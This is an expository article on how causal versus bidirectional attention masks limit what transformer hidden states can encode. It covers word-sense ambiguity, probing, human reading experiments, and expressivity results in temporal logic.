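# Bidirectional and left-to-right transformers: how the available context shapes what a language model encodes

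## What each word can see in the two kinds of transformer

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each unit of the text, and computes each vector partly from the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper on machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Transformers come in two main kinds. In a bidirectional model, the vector for each unit can draw on every other unit, before or after it. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented in *BERT* (2018). In a left-to-right model, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Meta's Llama, the vector can draw only on that unit and earlier ones. The tenth word of a sentence can therefore affect the vector for the second word in BERT but not in GPT.

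This rule limits what a model can encode about a word at that word's position. The two kinds of model also differ in their training and in how people usually extract vectors from them, so it is easy to mistake the effects of those differences for effects of the rule.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers in other fields, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens; BERT's had 30,000. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The original transformer adds a second vector to mark the token's position, although a causal mask (defined below) already provides some information about order.

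The embedding of "bank" is the same in a text about rivers and in a text about money. The layers above it make the vector sensitive to context. Each layer takes in one vector per position and returns another of the same length. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so a text of four tokens produces 48 hidden states. Anyone who wants to know what BERT encodes about a word has to choose one of the word's twelve hidden states or combine several. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers and hidden states of 16,384 numbers.

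Each layer has two main steps. Attention mixes information between positions, and then a feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights everywhere. The layer also adds its input back to its output and rescales each vector, again position by position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. Restricting which tokens attention can use therefore restricts the context available to the whole model.

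### Attention and its mask

Let $H$ be the matrix whose rows are the hidden states that enter a layer. An attention head (a layer runs several side by side) multiplies $H$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value for each token: $Q = HW_Q$, $K = HW_K$ and $V = HW_V$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the first should take from the second. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, the output of the head is

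$$\operatorname{Attn}(H)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. Row $i$ of $QK^{\top}$ holds the scores of token $i$ with every token in the text. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave training with extremely small gradients to work from. The softmax replaces each score in a row by its exponential and divides by the row's total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Multiplication by $V$ then gives each token a weighted average of the values.

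The term $M$ is the attention mask. For a text of four tokens, a causal mask and the absence of a mask look like this:

$$M_{\text{causal}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&0&-\infty\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{none}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the mask stands for a token that receives information, and each column for a token that supplies it. Adding zero leaves a score unchanged. Adding minus infinity makes its exponential zero, so the resulting weight is exactly zero. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls this arrangement future masking. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that making a layer bidirectional requires only removing the mask.

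In the text "the bank of the", the second row belongs to "bank". Its four scores after the division might be 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 0. These numbers are made up so that their exponentials round to 1, 2, 4 and 1.

| Token that supplies information | Score | Exponential | Weight with no mask | Weight under a causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| bank | 0.69 | 2 | 2/8 | 2/3 |
| of | 1.39 | 4 | 4/8 | 0 |
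| the | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |

With no mask, half of the weight in the average for "bank" goes to "of". The causal mask removes the third and fourth tokens, so the first two receive all the weight, still in a ratio of one to two.

Now let the values be single numbers instead of vectors, say 3, 6, 1 and 5. The output for "bank" is 24/8 = 3 with no mask and 15/3 = 5 under the causal mask. If another word with the value 9 and the same score replaces "of", the unmasked output rises to 7. The causal output stays at 5, as it would after any change to the third or fourth token.

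The last row of both matrices is all zeros, so in the first layer the final "the" gets the same attention weights with or without the causal mask. From the second layer on, its results differ too, because it draws on hidden states for "bank" and "of" that depend on whether the earlier layers used the causal mask.

In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, Singh (2026) warns that the pattern of attention weights does not reliably identify the procedure a model carries out. A zero set by the mask is safer to interpret, because it stays zero however training changes the other weights.

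### Why two texts with the same beginning share their hidden states

The mask keeps information from a later word from reaching an earlier one, even indirectly through intermediate positions over many layers. A short induction over the layers proves this.

Given tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, a transformer with a causal mask computes a hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ at each position $t$ after each layer $\ell$ that depends only on $x_1,\dots,x_t$.

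Before the first layer, $h_t^{(0)}$ is the embedding of $x_t$ plus the vector for position $t$. It depends on $x_t$ and no other token, so the claim holds at layer 0.

Suppose that the claim holds at layer $\ell$. At the next layer, the attention output at position $t$ is

$$a_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le t}\exp\!\left(q_t\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}.$$

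Every query, key and value here is computed from one of the hidden states $h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell)}$. By assumption, each $h_j^{(\ell)}$ with $j\le t$ is a function of $x_1,\dots,x_j$, so $a_t$ is a function of $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for every head in the layer. The remaining steps use only position $t$, so they bring in no further tokens, and the claim holds at layer $\ell+1$. By induction, it holds at every layer.

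The minus infinities go in before the softmax because of the denominator. If a programmer instead set the forbidden weights to zero after the softmax, the denominator would still include the scores of later tokens, and the remaining weights would carry some information about them.

A left-to-right model of any size, with any training, therefore has identical hidden states at every layer for the first four positions of "the bank of the river" and "the bank of the nation". This requires that the tokenizer split the shared beginning the same way in both texts, that the position vectors not depend on the total length, and that the computation contain no randomness. In practice, different hardware routines can still produce tiny rounding differences.

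Without a mask, the attention sum runs over all $n$ positions from the first layer on, so later tokens can influence the hidden state of an earlier one. Whether they do in a given model depends on its learned parameters, because a trained head may give later tokens almost no attention weight.

### Two training objectives

Left-to-right models learn by predicting the next token. At position $t$, an output layer turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training loss is $-\log P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$, averaged over the text, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The causal mask prevents position $t$ from copying the token at $t+1$, so all positions can make their predictions in the same pass. A single pass over 8,192 tokens, the length that Jurafsky and Martin give for Llama 3's training window, yields more than 8,000 predictions.

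The mask also saves work during generation. The model produces a token, appends it to the text and predicts again. By the induction above, the new token leaves all earlier hidden states unchanged, so their keys and values stay the same too. Software can store these keys and values in memory, in a KV cache, and compute only the new token's vectors at each step. In a bidirectional model, each appended token could change all earlier hidden states, so the stored keys and values would be out of date from the second layer upwards.

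BERT needed a different training task from left-to-right models because, as Devlin and colleagues explain, context from both sides would let a word indirectly "see itself". Even if each position were barred from attending to the word it had to predict, a neighbouring position could attend to that word at one layer and pass information about it back at the next. They therefore used masked language modelling, which hides some of the input tokens and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides.

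BERT's training procedure picked 15% of the tokens at random. It replaced 80% of these with a special placeholder token, replaced 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give the example "lunch was delicious", where the last word might be replaced with the placeholder, replaced with "gasp", or left unchanged. The procedure varies the treatment because the placeholder never occurs in ordinary use, and a model trained to make predictions only at placeholders might not make useful ones elsewhere. The loss counts only the chosen tokens, so the other 85% provide context but no prediction error, which Jurafsky and Martin call inefficient.

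The word "mask" has two senses here. Masked language modelling hides tokens in the input by replacing them with a placeholder. An attention mask determines which positions each position can attend to. BERT's attention mask doesn't block any positions, so every other position can still attend to the hidden token's position, but it contains the placeholder instead of the original token.

### Other arrangements of the same parts

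The names "encoder-only" for models like BERT and "decoder-only" for models like GPT come from the 2017 translation model, which had both an encoder and a decoder. Raschka, in *Understanding Encoder And Decoder LLMs*, finds "encoder-only" misleading because BERT-style models also turn vectors back into tokens during training. However, these models do not write text one token at a time.

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the input with no mask, and the decoder generates the output under a causal mask while also attending to everything the encoder produced. Mueller's *Large Language Models* (2026), a lecture in a university natural language processing course, still uses T5, a Google model from 2019, as its example of this design.

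A prefix model does something similar within a single stack of layers. Positions in the input, called the prefix, can all attend to one another, while a causal mask applies to the continuation. Google's PaliGemma (2024), which answers questions about images, treats the image and the question as the prefix.

Masked diffusion language models generate text by starting from placeholders and filling them in over several steps, often one block at a time. LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, trains on whole sequences with hidden tokens and generates in blocks of 32 tokens, according to *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Some designs combine left-to-right and bidirectional attention. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) converted a left-to-right model into a diffusion model that kept the causal mask over the prompt but used bidirectional attention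 over the text being generated. In a matched comparison, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 34.1 to 28.7.

### Features and probes

A feature is a property of the text that one can read from a hidden state, such as whether a noun is plural or which sense of a word applies. Features often correspond to directions in the vector space. Barolo gives the best-known example, from an older method that assigned each word one fixed vector. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is near the vector for "queen", so the direction from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the direction from "king" to "queen".

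Researchers usually find features with a probe, a classifier that learns to predict a linguistic property from a trained model's vectors without training the model further (Iyyer, 2024, lecture *Probing / interpretability*). They collect texts labeled for the property, take the hidden states from one layer and position, fit the classifier on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. A simple probe computes $p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned from the labels, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The vector $w$ is a candidate for the feature's direction.

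If the probe does well on new texts, the hidden state holds information about the property in a form that this type of classifier can extract. However, a large probe can work out a property that the hidden state contains only in raw form, and any probe may exploit the identity of the word, for instance if "bank" carries the label "money" in nine texts out of ten. Running the same probe on the plain embeddings, which contain no context, gives a baseline for how well it can do from word identity alone. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablation. Jurafsky and Martin describe experiments that set the output of selected attention heads to zero and then measure which abilities suffer.

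A failed probe is usually weak evidence that a model doesn't encode a property, because there may have been too few labelled texts, the classifier may have been too simple, or the information may be at another layer or position. In a left-to-right model, however, the causal mask can guarantee that the information is missing at a given position. Suppose two texts are identical up to and including position $t$ but have opposite labels because of the words after $t$. Their hidden states at $t$ are identical, so any probe of those states, however large, gives both texts the same answer and gets one of them wrong. It scores exactly 50% on a test made up entirely of such pairs. The model may still encode the property at some position after $t$.

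### What changes between BERT and GPT

The two kinds of transformer differ first in their attention mask. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as the first GPT to allow a comparison, and they call the two architectures nearly identical apart from the attention masking. The smaller BERT averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against 75.1 for GPT.

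However, the training objective and data changed along with the mask. To remove the difference in data, the same researchers trained a left-to-right version on BERT's texts and compared it with a bidirectional version. They trained neither on BERT's secondary task of judging whether two sentences belong together. On SQuAD, where a model has to mark the answer to a question inside a passage, the left-to-right version scored 77.8 and the bidirectional version 87.9. Their scores were much closer on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, at 92.1 and 92.6. The experiment still doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the objective, because the left-to-right version used both a causal mask and next-token prediction, while the bidirectional version used neither.

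The third difference, which the two tasks illustrate, is the position and layer at which someone reads the vector. For SQuAD, the classifier uses the hidden state at each word of the passage, and under a causal mask that state contains nothing from the words to its right. Sentiment classification needs only one vector for the whole text. BERT takes it from a special token at the start of the input, which can draw on everything after it. That position would be useless in a left-to-right model, because the first hidden state is identical for every text that starts with that token. The natural choice in such a model is the last position, the only one that can draw on the full text.

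The information in a vector also depends on its layer. When Devlin and colleagues left BERT's weights fixed and used its vectors to find names of people, places and organisations, the top layer gave a score of 94.9, the layer below it 95.6, and the top four layers together 96.1. The top layer is more specialised in a left-to-right model. Jurafsky and Martin note that the vector at a position represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones, since the output layer has to predict that token from it. GPT's top-layer vector at "bank" may therefore encode more about the word likely to come next than about "bank" itself.

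## The argument that later words shape the meaning of earlier ones

A left-to-right model computes the same hidden states for "bank" whether the text goes on to mention a river or a loan. Many researchers think this makes such models worse at representing what words mean. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, a study of word meaning in the layers of Llama 2, illustrate the problem with the phrases "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money". The argument runs as follows:

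1. The sense of a word often depends on words that follow it.
2. Under a causal mask, the hidden state at a word depends only on that word and the words before it.
3. Therefore, when the words that reveal the sense come later, the hidden state at the ambiguous word cannot show which sense the writer meant.

In the two phrases, only "the" comes before "bank", and it fits either sense of the word. The claim about the mask follows from the induction in the previous section.

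A word's embedding is the same in every sense, so it cannot make up for the missing context. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "current", as in "electric current", "ocean current" and "current account". Under a causal mask, "electric" and "ocean" can affect the hidden state at "current", but "account" cannot.

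Liu and colleagues write that left-to-right models "struggle to differentiate" the two senses of "bank" in their phrases. The two phrases produce identical hidden states at "bank", so those states don't differentiate the senses at all. The model as a whole may have less difficulty than the quote suggests, because it goes on to process "river" or "money".

### How much a hidden state can hold about the sense

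Let $S$ be the sense the writer meant, $X_{\le t}$ the text up to and including the ambiguous word, and $h_t$ the hidden state at that word, at any layer. Under a causal mask $h_t$ is a function of $X_{\le t}$. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(S;h_t)\le I(S;X_{\le t}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because anyone who has the text so far can run the model and obtain $h_t$, so $h_t$ cannot contain any information about the sense that the text so far does not.

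Suppose that "bank" has the financial sense in 70% of all texts that begin "the bank", and the riverside sense in the other 30%. All these texts share one hidden state at "bank", so a probe that reads it has to give them all the same answer. The best answer is "financial", which is right 70% of the time. Guessing at random doesn't help: a probe that answers "financial" with probability $q$ is right with probability $0.7q+0.3(1-q)$, which is highest when $q=1$. The remaining uncertainty is

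$$-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3\approx 0.88\text{ bits},$$

compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. No larger model, better training or cleverer probe can reduce it at that position.

If a model has learned how people use "bank", its hidden state at that position may well encode that the financial sense is more likely, and even how much more likely. But it can't encode which of the two senses this particular text will turn out to use.

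The 70% limit applies only to texts that begin "the bank". On a mixed test, the limit is the average over all the beginnings in it. If half the texts begin "the bank" and half begin "she paid the cheque into the bank", where the financial sense might be 99% likely, a probe could reach 84.5%, with an average of 0.48 bits of uncertainty left. A high score on a real dataset is therefore compatible with the argument, because the earlier context may usually be enough to identify the sense.

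Later words change the odds that an earlier word has a particular meaning, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose that "of the" follows "bank" in 10% of its financial uses and 50% of its riverside uses, and that "river" comes next in 0.1% of those financial cases and 20% of those riverside cases.

| Text so far | Probability of the financial sense | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
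| the bank | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| the bank of the | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| the bank of the river | 0.002 | 0.02 |

After "of the", the weights are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the financial sense and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the riverside sense, so the probability of the financial sense falls to 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. The riverside sense is now more likely, but the uncertainty has gone up slightly because 0.32 is closer to 0.5 than 0.7 is. Particular words can increase uncertainty, although further text never does so on average. The word "river" then removes nearly all the uncertainty.

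In a left-to-right model, only hidden states at "river" or later can reflect the last row of the table. In a bidirectional model, the hidden state at "bank" can too, because the whole phrase is available there. The same inequality applies to both models, but its right-hand side includes more text for the bidirectional one.

The 70% figure is invented but realistic. Leinenger, Myslín and colleagues (2017), in *Do resource constraints affect lexical processing?*, asked 33 people to write a sentence for each of 80 ambiguous words and counted how often each meaning came up. For the 32 words they then selected for an experiment, the more common meaning appeared in 56% to 87% of the sentences, with an average of 72%. If earlier context doesn't help, the uncertainty about which meaning is intended ranges from 0.99 bits at 56% to 0.56 bits at 87%. "Bank" more often refers to money, and Vitello, Warren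 and colleagues (2014), in *Roles of frontal and temporal regions in reinterpreting semantically ambiguous sentences*, use it as their example of a word with one dominant meaning.

### How often the deciding words come later

How much this argument matters in practice depends on how often the earlier context leaves a word's meaning unclear. That is hard to count because people disagree about which word reveals the meaning. Leinenger and colleagues asked six people to pick the first word in each of a set of short sentences that made the meaning of the ambiguous word clear. In 70.3% of the sentences, the six did not all choose the same word.

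*Recovery from misinterpretations during online sentence processing* (Blott, Rodd and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that as many as 80% of common English words are ambiguous. The estimate does not measure how many of them remain ambiguous once a reader knows the preceding text.

Liu and colleagues give more direct figures for the Word-in-Context test (WiC), in which a model judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The word comes first in its sentence in 19.2% of the cases with verbs and 14.3% of those with nouns. In these cases a left-to-right model has no earlier context, so its hidden state at that word depends on the word alone. Such cases are probably rarer in ordinary prose, because WiC's sentences come from dictionaries and similar resources, where examples often start with the verb, and because a sentence in an article or a conversation usually follows other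 sentences.

Another approach measures how much a bidirectional model's output for a word changes as later words arrive. In *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, Madureira and Schlangen (2020) gave BERT and several older networks sentences one word at a time. After each word, the network labelled everything it had received so far, for example with parts of speech, and the researchers counted how often it changed an earlier label. The networks kept most of their accuracy when tested this way, though BERT's fell more than the others'. Waiting for one or two more words before assigning a label made the output more stable.

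The next word also mattered most in *What the Future Brings* (2020), which studied a speech synthesis system. The study compared the system's vectors for each token with and without the rest of the sentence. A token's vector usually moved most towards its final value when the system received one more word. The system uses these vectors for pronunciation and intonation, so a change in a vector may not reflect a change in meaning. Still, both studies suggest that much of the useful later context is nearby.

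Some kinds of word depend on later words more than others. English verbs usually come before their objects, and the object often selects the sense: one can draw a picture, a crowd or a gun. Liu and colleagues attribute Llama 2's lower WiC accuracy on verbs than on nouns to this word order. The meaning of a modal verb can also depend on later words. "He must be home by ten" normally states an obligation and "he must be home by now" a conclusion, but the sentences differ only in their last word. In the speech synthesis study, when the system had little later context, the vectors for function words and punctuation were further from their final values than those for content words. The vector for "to" was further from its final value when followed by "be" than when followed by "Kitty".

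A pronoun can come before the name it refers to, as in "When she won, Maria thanked her coach". In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at "she" can reflect that the pronoun is feminine and singular, but it has no access to "Maria".

In garden-path sentences, a later word changes how readers should parse several earlier ones. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, give the example "the old man the boat", where "old" turns out to be a noun and "man" a verb. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?* discusses "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Readers first take the baby to be the one Anna dressed, and only "played" shows that Anna dressed herself. Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, recorded readers' eye movements on sentences with this kind of temporary ambiguity. When the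 less expected structure was correct, readers' eyes paused longer as soon as they reached the part that revealed it.

Such sentences are rare, and many properties of a word don't depend on what follows it. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict how concrete people judged a word to be in its sentence, and how strongly they associated it with sight, hearing and other senses. Probes on the hidden states of unmodified Llama models did about as well as probes on BERT's. The word and its earlier context evidently contained most of the information needed to predict these ratings.

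### Whether prediction can replace the missing words

Because a left-to-right model is trained to predict the next token, its hidden state at "bank" may contain information about likely continuations. This might make up for not having access to the words that actually follow.

Guessing the later words can't get a model past 70% in the case above, because the guess adds no information to the earlier text it comes from. If a model produces a continuation $G$ from $X_{\le t}$, with any randomness independent of the writer's intention, then $I(S;G)\le I(S;X_{\le t})$ by the same theorem. Learning to predict well does help a model reach 70%, because the model has to learn how people use "bank" and what kinds of text mention it.

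Such guesses can be far from the real text. Madureira and Schlangen had GPT-2 complete each partial sentence and gave BERT the result in place of the missing words. From "Heating" alone, the first word of "Heating oil prices also rose", GPT-2 produced a sentence about heating something up to 500°F, which turned part of a phrase about fuel into a word for an activity. The guesses averaged below 0.004 against the real continuations on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU doesn't measure sense, so some guesses may have implied the right sense in quite different words.

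Even so, partial sentences harmed BERT's labelling less when invented endings were added. The inequality implies that these endings gave BERT no new information about the real sentence. They probably helped because BERT had trained on complete sentences and made better use of the words it had when the input resembled one.

The argument works differently for text that a model writes itself. If the model always chooses its most probable next token, the text so far determines everything it will write after "bank". No uncertainty about the sense remains, so the bound allows the hidden state at "bank" to encode the sense fully. Whether a model does plan ahead in this way is an empirical question. With random sampling, some uncertainty returns, because later random choices may affect which sense the continuation fits.

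### People also meet words in order

Readers and listeners also come to "bank" before "river", and they usually understand the phrase, but this order of processing can still cause difficulty. In experiments with words whose sense becomes clear only later, people do recover the intended sense, but with some difficulty, and they fail in many cases.

Blott and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 96 native speakers of American English as they read sentences and decided whether each one made sense. A typical sentence was "Sally worried that the ball was going to be too crowded for her liking", where "crowded" reveals that the ball is a dance. A matched version replaced "ball" with "town", and other sentences were nonsense. Four to eight words separated the ambiguous noun from the revealing word, which gave readers time to settle on the more common meaning.

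Participants accepted 92.2% of the unambiguous sentences but only 63.6% of the ambiguous ones. They therefore judged more than a third of the ambiguous sentences to be nonsense, although those sentences made sense. When they answered correctly, they took about 440 milliseconds longer on the ambiguous sentences.

The eye movements suggest that the trouble arose after people had read past the ambiguous noun. When they first read "ball", they spent no longer on it than on an unambiguous noun. Just after "crowded", they looked back in 39% of the ambiguous sentences and 32% of the unambiguous ones. At the end of the sentence, they looked back in 77% and 66%, respectively. They also spent about 34 milliseconds longer rereading the ambiguous noun than the unambiguous one.

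Leinenger and colleagues found a similar pattern among 60 readers. The sentences began alike, for example "The toast I made was really", and ended either "delicious with blackberry jam" or "eloquent and well-delivered". When the ending required the rarer meaning, readers looked back from it to the ambiguous word in about 25% of cases, compared with 19% for the more common meaning. Adding a neutral phrase of about four words, such as "a few days ago", before the ending made no difference. Readers may choose the more common meaning at once and revise it later, or they may keep both meanings in mind, each weighted by its probability. The result fits either account. Under a causal mask, a hidden state at "toast" could do little more than represent both meanings with such weights.

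Listeners cannot look back, so they have to revise from memory. In *Syntactic Computations in the Language Network*, people heard an ambiguous phrase and then judged whether a given word could continue the sentence. They rejected 34% of the words that required the less common reading, 13% of those that fitted the more common one and 6% of those that followed an unambiguous phrase. Vitello and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people as they listened to sentences such as "The woman had to make the toast with a very old microphone". These sentences produced more activity in regions of the left frontal and temporal lobes than matched unambiguous sentences did, especially when the ambiguous word was strongly biased towards the wrong meaning. The researchers interpret this as reinterpretation of the sentence.

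These experiments support the premise that later words change how people understand earlier ones. The comparison with people only partly defends the causal mask, however, because people can revise their understanding of an earlier word. A reader who returns to "ball" already knows that the event was crowded. In a left-to-right transformer, later words cannot change the hidden state at "ball", so any revision must happen at later positions, unless someone gives the model the sentence a second time.

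### What one hidden state lacks and what the model lacks

After processing "the bank of the river", a left-to-right model has a hidden state for each of the five tokens. The hidden state at "river" can draw on "bank", so the model may represent the riverside sense there while the hidden state at "bank" stays the same. This is the most important reply to the argument. Even if the argument's premises are true, it doesn't follow that the model lacks the sense just because the hidden state at "bank" lacks it, though people often make this inference without stating it.

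Which of the two matters depends on the use. A model that answers a question about the phrase produces its answer from positions after "river", where the full phrase is available. Someone who extracts the vector at "bank" to look up the word's dictionary sense gets the same vector for both phrases.

One way to help the second user is to put a summary of the whole text at the start of the input. *Causal2Vec* (2025), a method for obtaining text vectors from left-to-right models, uses a small bidirectional encoder to encode this summary as a vector. The causal mask still applies, but the context before "bank" now includes a vector that can carry information about the later word "river".

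Hidden states that leave an early word ambiguous may do some harm even when only the final answer matters. Later tokens use "bank" through its key and value, which the model computed before it reached "river". Song and colleagues designed an attention mechanism that updates some of the keys of earlier tokens as the text grows, without letting the model see any token it has yet to predict. Models with this mechanism predicted text better than ordinary left-to-right models at every size the researchers tried. The mechanism also changes how the model calculates its attention weights, so updating the keys may explain only part of the improvement.

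*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested how order affects models' answers to multiple-choice questions about a passage, placing the passage either before the question and options or after them. In both orders, the last position can draw on the whole prompt. Yet the left-to-right transformers scored 14.7 percentage points lower when the passage came last. FalconMamba, a left-to-right model without softmax attention, lost 18.5 points. Dream, a diffusion language model that uses bidirectional attention within blocks of text, lost almost nothing. The paper attributes the drop to the passage coming too late to affect the hidden states of the answer options. The comparison with Dream supports this, although Dream also had a different training objective, and the left-to-right models may have seen fewer examples with the passage at the end.

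Two hidden states can be close together and still differ in a way the model uses, so similar hidden states for two senses of a word don't show that the model has lost a sense. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) followed such pairs through the layers of three left-to-right models. According to Marques and colleagues, who summarise the work, the hidden states for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together towards the top, but the models' predictions differed most in those late layers. The study then used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes, and found that the late hidden states still affected the predictions. In a left-to-right model, however, the hidden states at "bank" in "the bank of the river" and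 "the bank to save money" are identical, because the words that distinguish the senses come later.

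## What the mathematics says a mask allows and forbids

The last position can draw on the whole text, so the limit on what the hidden state at "bank" can encode does not apply there. Even at the last position, a model may be unable to compute some fact about the text. Theorists study this second limit by asking what a class of transformers can compute exactly when the weights can be chosen freely.

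### Reading the answer at the end or at every position

The standard test uses strings of letters, with each letter as a token. In this field a language is any set of strings, such as all strings made from the letters a, b and c that contain an a. A transformer recognises the language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others, whatever their length. Its output at one position, either the last letter or an end marker after it, determines whether it accepts the string.

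Other tasks require an output at every position, so the transformer computes a function from sequences to sequences. Suppose the task is to mark each a that has a c somewhere after it. The transformer must then mark the a in "abc" but not the a in "abb". Under a causal mask, the hidden states at that a are identical in the two strings, so no choice of weights gives the right output for both. A bidirectional transformer with information about the letters' positions can do the task, because it can use the c when computing the output at the a.

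A left-to-right transformer can still determine, at the end of the string, whether any a has a c after it. At each c it checks whether an a came earlier, and at the end marker it checks whether any c passed that test. Not every property that seems to need later context can be turned into a check on earlier context in this way. For simplified transformers, there are exact results on which ones can.

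### A logic of "earlier" and "later"

These results use linear temporal logic, whose formulas are true or false at each position of a string. The simplest formulas name a letter. Larger ones use "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that refer to other positions:

| Formula | True at position $t$ if |
|---|---|
| a | the letter at $t$ is an a |
| earlier φ | φ is true at some position before $t$ |
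| later φ | φ is true at some position after $t$ |
| φ since ψ | ψ is true at some position before $t$, and φ at every position in between |

A fourth operator, "until", is the mirror image of "since". A string satisfies a formula if the formula is true one step past the string's end. So "earlier a" defines the strings that contain an a, and "earlier (c and earlier a)" defines the strings in which a c appears somewhere after an a.

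Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, showed that one type of transformer recognises exactly the languages that temporal logic can define. It uses hard attention, in which each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or the rightmost one. It has no position encodings, the vectors that mark where a token stands. Its masks are strict, so a position can attend to the positions on one side of it but not to itself.

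Those are the star-free languages, which can be built from single letters by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for "repeat any number of times". The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because they are exactly the nonempty strings that don't start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The strings made up of an even number of a's don't form a star-free language.

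Yang and colleagues also proved that a causal mask with ties broken to the right is enough, so heads that look in the other direction, or in both, add no new languages. This follows from a 1980 theorem that "since" can replace all the other temporal operators if one evaluates the formula at the end of the string. The researchers note that the result does not carry over to tasks with an output at every position, such as marking each a that has a c somewhere after it.

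Real models use soft attention, which spreads weight over many positions. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, found the corresponding result for soft attention. They assume that every number in the model has a fixed number of bits, the causal mask is strict, there are no position encodings, and the model accepts or rejects the string at an end marker. Under these assumptions, transformers recognise exactly the languages definable with "earlier" as the only temporal operator.

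The proof goes in both directions. To turn a formula into a transformer, it reserves a coordinate of the hidden state that holds 1 where the formula is true and 0 elsewhere. For "earlier φ", an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the earlier positions where φ holds, so its output is above zero if there is at least one. With too many such positions, each weight rounds to zero and the head fails. In the common 16-bit format, the bound in the proof is about 17 million positions. A second layer fixes this by attending only to the positions where φ holds and the first head still worked, which are always few enough that their weights don't round to zero.

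In the other direction, each coordinate has a fixed number of bits, so it can take only finitely many values, and a formula can describe when each value occurs. The sums inside attention require only counting up to a fixed number, which "earlier" can express. For example, "earlier (a and earlier a)" is true when at least two a's came before.

### The last letter other than b

Consider the strings over a, b and c whose last letter other than b is an a. "cabb" belongs to this language, while "acb" and "bbb" do not. With a "later" operator, the definition is short:

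$$\text{earlier}\,(a \text{ and not later } c).$$

The formula is true exactly when some a has no c after it. If the last letter other than b is an a, only b's follow it, so the formula is true. Conversely, if some a has no c after it, only a's and b's follow it, so the last letter other than b must be an a.

The earlier reversal fails here. Li and Cotterell's theorem gives a test based on finite automata, machines that read a string one letter at a time and are always in one of a fixed set of states. A language is definable with "earlier" alone if and only if its smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. The smallest automaton for this language has two states, one for "the last letter other than b was an a" and one for everything else. Reading an a leads to the first state, reading a c leads to the second, and reading a b changes nothing. On "acac" the automaton returns to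 states it has left, so "earlier" alone cannot define the language.

A lemma in the same proof gives a more direct reason. Any formula whose "earlier" operators are nested at most $K$ deep has the same truth value on "ac" repeated $K$ times as on that string with one more a at the end, although only the longer string belongs to the language. With two levels, "earlier (a and earlier c)" is true of "aca" and false of "ac", but it is true of both "acaca" and "acac". A third level separates those two, since "earlier (a and earlier (a and earlier c))" requires two a's that each follow a c. Three levels fail on a longer pair, and because each formula, like each transformer, has a fixed depth, every formula fails at some length.

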